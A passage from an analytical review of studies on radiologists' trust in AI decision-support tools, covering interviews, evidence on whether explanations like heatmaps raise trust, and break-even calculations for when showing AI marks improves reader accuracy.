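The physicians in Prinster's study had just encountered a fictional AI. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) instead interviewed 11 radiologists who had each used AI for chest X-rays for four years and now used it daily. They also interviewed 10 experts who develop or study AI for medical imaging, most of them at public universities. The interviews took place online in Thai and typically lasted 20–30 minutes. The researchers grouped the answers into themes.

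Both groups considered heatmaps and confidence levels the most basic information that a system should display. They differed more on the details:

| | Radiologists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | One they can switch on and off, at the same size as the original image, with each region matched to a finding | A display that suits the task, such as an outline for some diseases and an overall pattern for others |
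| Confidence | A level for each finding, and information about how the system calculates it | Clear warnings when a prediction is borderline |
| Written reasons | The type of lesion and why the AI flagged it, without much text on the screen | Short explanations in the style of a radiology report |
| Background | Which findings the system handles well or badly | The data used to train the system and how developers validated it |

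The radiologists varied in how much they cared about the confidence level, and one said she was mainly interested in the heatmap. Several worried about clutter. One was annoyed when the software made a separate heatmap for every tiny finding. The radiologists also wanted an easy way to report repeated mistakes, such as the AI flagging a nipple shadow or a heart monitor wire.

An AI expert pointed out that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place. A radiologist could easily assume that it does when the two appear together. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong also cite a usability test of another chest X-ray system in which radiologists were unsure what the confidence values meant.

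Several radiologists said they read the image, form a preliminary diagnosis, look at the AI's output, and return to the image to compare the two. This resembles second-reader use, which made veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study less likely to follow the AI. But one radiologist said that when the AI marks the area she was already concerned about, "then we're done". That works well if she and the AI make different mistakes, but if both mistake the same rib crossing for a nodule, their agreement will make her more confident in the error.

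The radiologists' routine is also self-reported. Nobody watched them read, and a radiologist who sometimes looks at the AI first on a busy day might not mention it. Most participants thought that physicians more often trust AI too little than too much. They may be right, and Hong's trainees did reject a lot of correct advice, but people find it hard to notice their own over-reliance.

The interviews are better evidence about what experienced users want, although the display they prefer may not be the one that helps them most, as with Tang's radiologists. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong did not show participants a common example, so two people who asked for "a heatmap" may have had different displays in mind. All of the radiologists already used AI every day, so the sample leaves out radiologists who had tried it and stopped.

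Experience may help radiologists match their trust in a system's advice to how likely it is to be right, an effect that short experiments can miss. Several said they had learned which findings their system tends to get wrong and checked those more carefully. The physicians in Prinster's study had little chance to develop this kind of trust over eight cases.

### Explanations and stated trust

The wider evidence on whether explanations increase trust is mixed. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies of clinicians published by March 2023, covering several areas of medicine. Five found that explanations increased trust, two found that they raised or lowered it depending on the explanation, and three found no clear effect.

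These counts are less informative than they seem because the studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked 295 physicians in Taiwan about explanations and their willingness to use AI. Evans and colleagues asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed. Cabitza and colleagues used radiologists' confidence in their own readings of knee images as a proxy for trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies.

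The review lists the 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues as showing no effect on trust. This matches the result for physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, but non-radiologists rated the advice more highly when it came with arrows.

One study in the review, by Naiseh and colleagues, looked at what clinicians did as well as how they felt. In it, 41 physicians and pharmacists made decisions about chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

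A newer review separates attitudes from results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covered 45 studies with at least 30 participants each:

| | Higher with explanations | No effect | Lower with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes related to trust (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Performance with the AI (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |

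A useful explanation should lower trust when the AI's advice is wrong. In two of the studies in this review, trust did fall when the AI explained wrong advice. Radiologists described something similar in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of cancer scans. They said explanations on the image raised their confidence in the AI when the explanations matched what they saw, and lowered it when the explanations exposed errors. But an explanation that matches what a radiologist sees may still be wrong, because the radiologist may be wrong too.

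Lower stated trust can also accompany better decisions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), clinicians trusted the system less when it explained how each feature contributed to its prediction (average rating 4.62) than when it displayed a standard clinical score (4.95). Displaying the AI's performance figures also lowered trust, perhaps by reminding clinicians that it makes mistakes.

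Despite results like these, researchers often treat more trust or agreement as success. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reports that 28 of 57 studies found increases in stated trust, confidence or willingness to use AI, and 11 found positive changes in behaviour. Its examples of positive behaviour include higher acceptance rates and fewer overrides, which are improvements only when the advice is right.

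Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept advice only when trust in it is justified. Studying this properly requires measuring attitudes, decisions and performance together, which only 5 of the 45 studies did.

Even this review overstates the evidence on wrong advice. It reports that in three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often than they did without an explanation. One of the three appears to be Prinster's, judging by the results the review cites from it elsewhere. But that experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't support the claim.

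## When gains from correct advice outweigh losses from wrong advice

A marked region that helps readers when the AI's advice is right and harms them when it is wrong can still be worth showing if the AI is right often enough. Senoner's results suggest that the AI needs to be right on only about 42% of cases. However, this figure depends on the doubtful assumptions that all errors are equally bad and that readers rely equally on a good AI and a poor one.

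### The break-even accuracy

Let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right. Then:

reader accuracy = p × (accuracy with right advice) + (1 − p) × (accuracy with wrong advice)

Suppose that adding a mark raises accuracy by G points when the advice is right and lowers it by L points when the advice is wrong. Overall accuracy then changes by p × G − (1 − p) × L. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even point:

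break-even p = L / (G + L)

The mark improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more often than this.

In a yes/no task, a reader who follows right advice or overrules wrong advice is correct, so the rates of doing so are the reader's accuracies when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, the heatmap raised the first rate from 72.4% to 82.1%, so G is 9.7, and lowered the second from 57.7% to 50.8%, so L is 6.9. The break-even AI accuracy is 6.9/16.6, or about 42%. The AI in that experiment was right on 90% of the images, for which the formula gives a reader accuracy of 79.0% with the heatmap and 70.9% without it.

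The 42% break-even is rough because the loss was estimated from only five images. A true loss of 15 points is consistent with the data and would raise the break-even to 61%. If the heatmap did no harm, it would help however often the AI was wrong. The gain is uncertain too, since the published test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 16 points.

Prinster's accuracies give a lower break-even. Compared with example images, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, so the two break even when 25% of the advice is right (2.5/10). But the loss was not significant, and a hospital can't use this estimate to decide whether to add a box to a plain label, because the comparison was with example images. Bernstein's data have no break-even because the radiologists did better with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong,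 though practice may explain the improvement.

A low break-even also doesn't show that a mark helps readers judge the advice. A mark that only made advice more persuasive might lead readers to follow 8 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice. Its break-even would be 8/16, or 50%, so it would improve accuracy with any AI that is right more than half the time. Senoner's break-even of 42% isn't far from this, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more might have worked almost as well as the heatmap.

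### Weighting the two kinds of error

A hospital may consider it worse for a radiologist to follow wrong advice than to overrule right advice, perhaps because it feels responsible for errors that its own software introduced. Let k be how many times worse. The loss then counts k times:

break-even p = kL / (G + kL)

| Cost ratio k | Senoner's rates | Senoner's gain with a 15-point loss | Prinster's accuracies |
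|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 61% | 25% |
| 5 | 78% | 89% | 63% |
| 10 | 88% | 94% | 77% |

At k = 10, Senoner's AI barely exceeds the 88% threshold, and with the larger loss it would fall below it. The choice of k therefore matters at least as much as the measured rates, and no reader study can determine k.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

A single k has a more serious problem. It classifies errors by what the AI advised, but the harm to the patient depends on what the reader got wrong:

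| | Lesion present | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Reader overrules right advice | Missed lesion | False alarm |
| Reader follows wrong advice | Missed lesion | False alarm |

A missed cancer does the patient the same harm whether the radiologist ignored a correct warning or believed a wrong all-clear. The harm depends much more on whether the error is a missed cancer or a false alarm, because a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary CT scan.

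It makes more sense to give a missed lesion one cost, M, and a false alarm another, F. The value of a mark is then:

M × (extra lesions found) + F × (false alarms avoided)

Each count still combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. For instance, the extra lesions readers found include both those the AI flagged and those it missed, and a mark may affect the two groups differently.

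This changes the conclusion about Senoner's heatmap. With k = 15, the break-even is 91%, so by the simpler formula the heatmap should not be shown. Yet radiologists detected just as many lesions with it and had fewer false alarms. If the heatmap really has no effect on detection, it is worth showing whatever the values of M and F. The larger k gives the wrong answer because nearly all of the heatmap's apparent effects, good and bad, were on healthy images, where following a wrong warning and overruling a correct all-clear both result in a false alarm.

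However, the detection result had a standard error of 2.2 points, so the heatmap could have lowered detection by as much as 4.4 points. In that case, among 1,000 patients with the same share of lesions as in the experiment, there would be about 6 more missed lesions and 81 fewer false alarms. The heatmap would then do net harm if a missed lesion were more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm, and many physicians would put the ratio for cancer much higher.

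Marks also can't do much about false all-clears, one of the most harmful kinds of wrong advice, because there is no region to mark. In the mammography experiment that AuntMinnie describes, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a case was clear. The advice itself caused this drop, which may be much larger than any loss caused by how the system displays its findings.

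### How prevalence changes the sum

Researchers enrich their sets of images with disease, so the AI's errors in a reader study are not a typical mix. Senoner's AI detected 5 of 7 lesions and correctly cleared 40 of 43 healthy images. If those rates stayed the same in other populations, 1,000 patients would produce these results:

| Share with a lesion | AI right (p) | Lesions the AI misses | AI false alarms |
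|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 143 | 35 |
| 14% (Senoner's images) | 90% | 40 | 60 |
| 1% | 93% | 3 | 69 |

The AI's overall accuracy changes by only 11 points, but its errors change from mostly missed lesions to almost entirely false alarms. A loss measured on one mix of errors may not apply to another, even when p is similar.

Suppose a mark raises the share of AI-flagged lesions that readers find by 5 percentage points, but also raises the share of the AI's false alarms that they accept by 10 points. When half of the patients have a lesion, readers find about 18 more lesions and order 3 or 4 more needless CTs. When 1% have one, readers find about 0.4 more lesions and order about 7 more needless CTs, or roughly 19 needless CTs for each extra lesion found. A mark that clearly helps in a reader study, where lesions are common, could therefore be of doubtful benefit in a screening programme,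 where they are rare.

Real screening data suggest that false marks would be common. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three AI systems made 65 to 147 false-positive detections per 1,000 examinations, while the human first readers made 2. All three systems also had higher detection rates than the first readers, so the false marks are no reason to dismiss them. But if only a few people in every 1,000 have cancer, most of the marks a radiologist sees will be wrong. The effect of marks on false alarms will then matter a great deal, and we can't judge it from Senoner's three images.

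Low prevalence also makes an AI's all-clears look better than they are. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes an emergency department sample in which 4 of 346 chest radiographs showed a pneumothorax. The AI missed one of the four, yet 99.7% of its all-clears were correct (its negative predictive value). A system that called every image clear would have scored 98.8%. A radiologist who judged the AI by its all-clears would have good reason to trust it despite the missed case.

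### A high-accuracy and a low-accuracy AI

The break-even formula treats G and L as fixed. If readers rely more on a better AI, its errors will be rarer but more likely to mislead them. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, tested how readers responded to two systems of different quality.

Twenty thoracic radiologists and ten residents read 120 chest radiographs without AI. Half of the images came from patients with lung cancer, who had 63 cancers between them. The researchers then split the readers into two groups that had performed equally well, and each group read the images again with a different AI, one trained on the full training dataset and the other on only 10% of it. Readers didn't know that there were two AIs.

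RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) gives each system's accuracy on easy, intermediate and hard images. The confidence intervals show how many images were in each category, which makes it possible to work out the totals:

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographs the AI got right | 106 of 120 (88%) | 92 of 120 (77%) |
| Cancers the AI found | 49 of 63 (78%) | 36 of 63 (57%) |
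| Readers' area under the ROC curve, without and with AI | 0.77, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Readings changed to follow the AI | 224 of 334 (67%) | 229 of 386 (59%) |

With the high-accuracy AI, readers' sensitivity for individual cancers rose from 53% to 63% and their specificity from 88% to 94%. Neither improved with the low-accuracy AI. Chang Min Park, who led the study, concluded that AI helps only when it performs at least as well as the reader. The results roughly fit this, since the low-accuracy AI found about as many cancers as the readers did alone. But the rule is too strict in general, because an AI that performs worse than the reader can still help if it finds cancers the reader misses and the reader can recognise when it is right.

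Morton (2023), in *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, reports that readers changed their answers between sessions more often with the better AI (67%) than with the other AI (59%). These percentages apparently cover only the readings in which the AI disagreed with the reader's original answer, which numbered 334 for the better AI and 386 for the other. The two groups of 15 readers changed almost the same number of answers overall, about 12% of 1,800 in each group, because readers disagreed with the better AI less often.

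Park attributes the difference to people being more susceptible to an AI that performs well. This is plausible, but the same difference could arise even if reliance didn't change. Suppose readers in both groups accepted 75% of the AI's right corrections and 45% of its wrong ones. If 73% of the better AI's corrections were right, readers would accept 67% overall. If 47% of the weaker AI's corrections were right, they would accept 59%. Readers would seem to trust the better AI more only because more of its corrections were right. Reporting acceptance rates separately for right and wrong corrections would settle this.

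Both systems displayed a location map for suspected nodules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of marks either. Two of its cases show how an AI can change an experienced reader's mind in either direction. A radiologist with 16 years of experience first called a radiograph normal, then correctly marked a 6.8 cm cancer after the better AI highlighted it. Another, with 17 years of experience, correctly marked a 3 cm cancer but withdrew the finding when the weaker AI classified the image as normal.

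### If reliance does change

Higher reliance would matter little if all errors were equally harmful. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and that showing its explanation raises readers' accuracy by Senoner's 9.7 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.9 points when the AI is wrong. Overall, accuracy improves by 8.9 points. If readers trust this AI so much that the loss doubles, accuracy still improves by 8.5 points. But if following wrong advice is ten times as bad as overruling right advice, doubling the loss cuts the net benefit from 5.8 to 2.3.

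The gain from marks may also shrink as the AI improves. If readers already follow 95% of an excellent AI's correct advice without a mark, the mark can add at most 5 points. If it added 2 points and the loss stayed at Senoner's 6.9 points, the share of advice that must be correct for marks to break even would rise from 42% to 78%. A better AI could therefore give less reason to add marks, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

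Reliance may depend on the type of error as well as the number. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* compared two versions of a chest radiograph system, one tuned to miss little and the other to raise few false alarms. Less experienced readers detected significantly more with either version, but experts did so only with the version that raised fewer false alarms. The researchers suggest that the many positive results from the more sensitive version may have led experts to rely on it less. That would be a sensible response to frequent false alarms, but experts would also miss some of the abnormalities it correctly detected. The evidence for this is limited because it has the same weakness as Gaube's comparison of radiologists with other physicians.

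The value of p also varies between images. In Lee's experiment, even the better AI was right on only 7 of the 18 hardest radiographs (39%), below Senoner's break-even. It was right on all 82 of the easy ones, where readers needed the least help. A mark could therefore improve average accuracy while doing harm on the hardest images. That harm might be smaller than the formula predicts, because readers would have got many of those images wrong anyway. Testing this would require measuring G and L separately for easy and hard images.

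### Differences between readers

Some readers gain more from AI than others, so a break-even point based on averages may not apply to a particular radiologist. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed data from the same experiment for 227 radiologists, counting any probability above 50% as a "yes". Their accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a reduction of only about one error in twenty.

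Martin then looked at radiologists' accuracy and calibration, both measured without AI. Calibration here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy, so someone who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated by this measure. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 points more from the AI (p = 0.005). Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more (p = 0.026).

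Calibration plausibly helps because a radiologist who knows when they are likely to be wrong can rely on the AI only in those cases. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. When Martin gave every radiologist equal weight, the p-value for calibration rose to 0.054, and a more detailed measure that compared confidence with accuracy at ten levels showed no significant association (p = 0.24). The detailed measure is arguably the better test, since a radiologist who is overconfident on half the cases and underconfident on the other half can look perfectly calibrated on average.

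Both associations are also small compared with the variation from case to case, which had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. A hospital couldn't use them to decide which radiologists should see the AI's advice. It would have even less basis for deciding which should see marks, since Martin's data compare reading with and without AI, not with and without marks. But the associations are a reason to measure G and L for individual readers where possible. Matsumoto's Radiologist 2, who followed nearly every box, would need a much more accurate AI than the two colleagues who rejected most of the false boxes.
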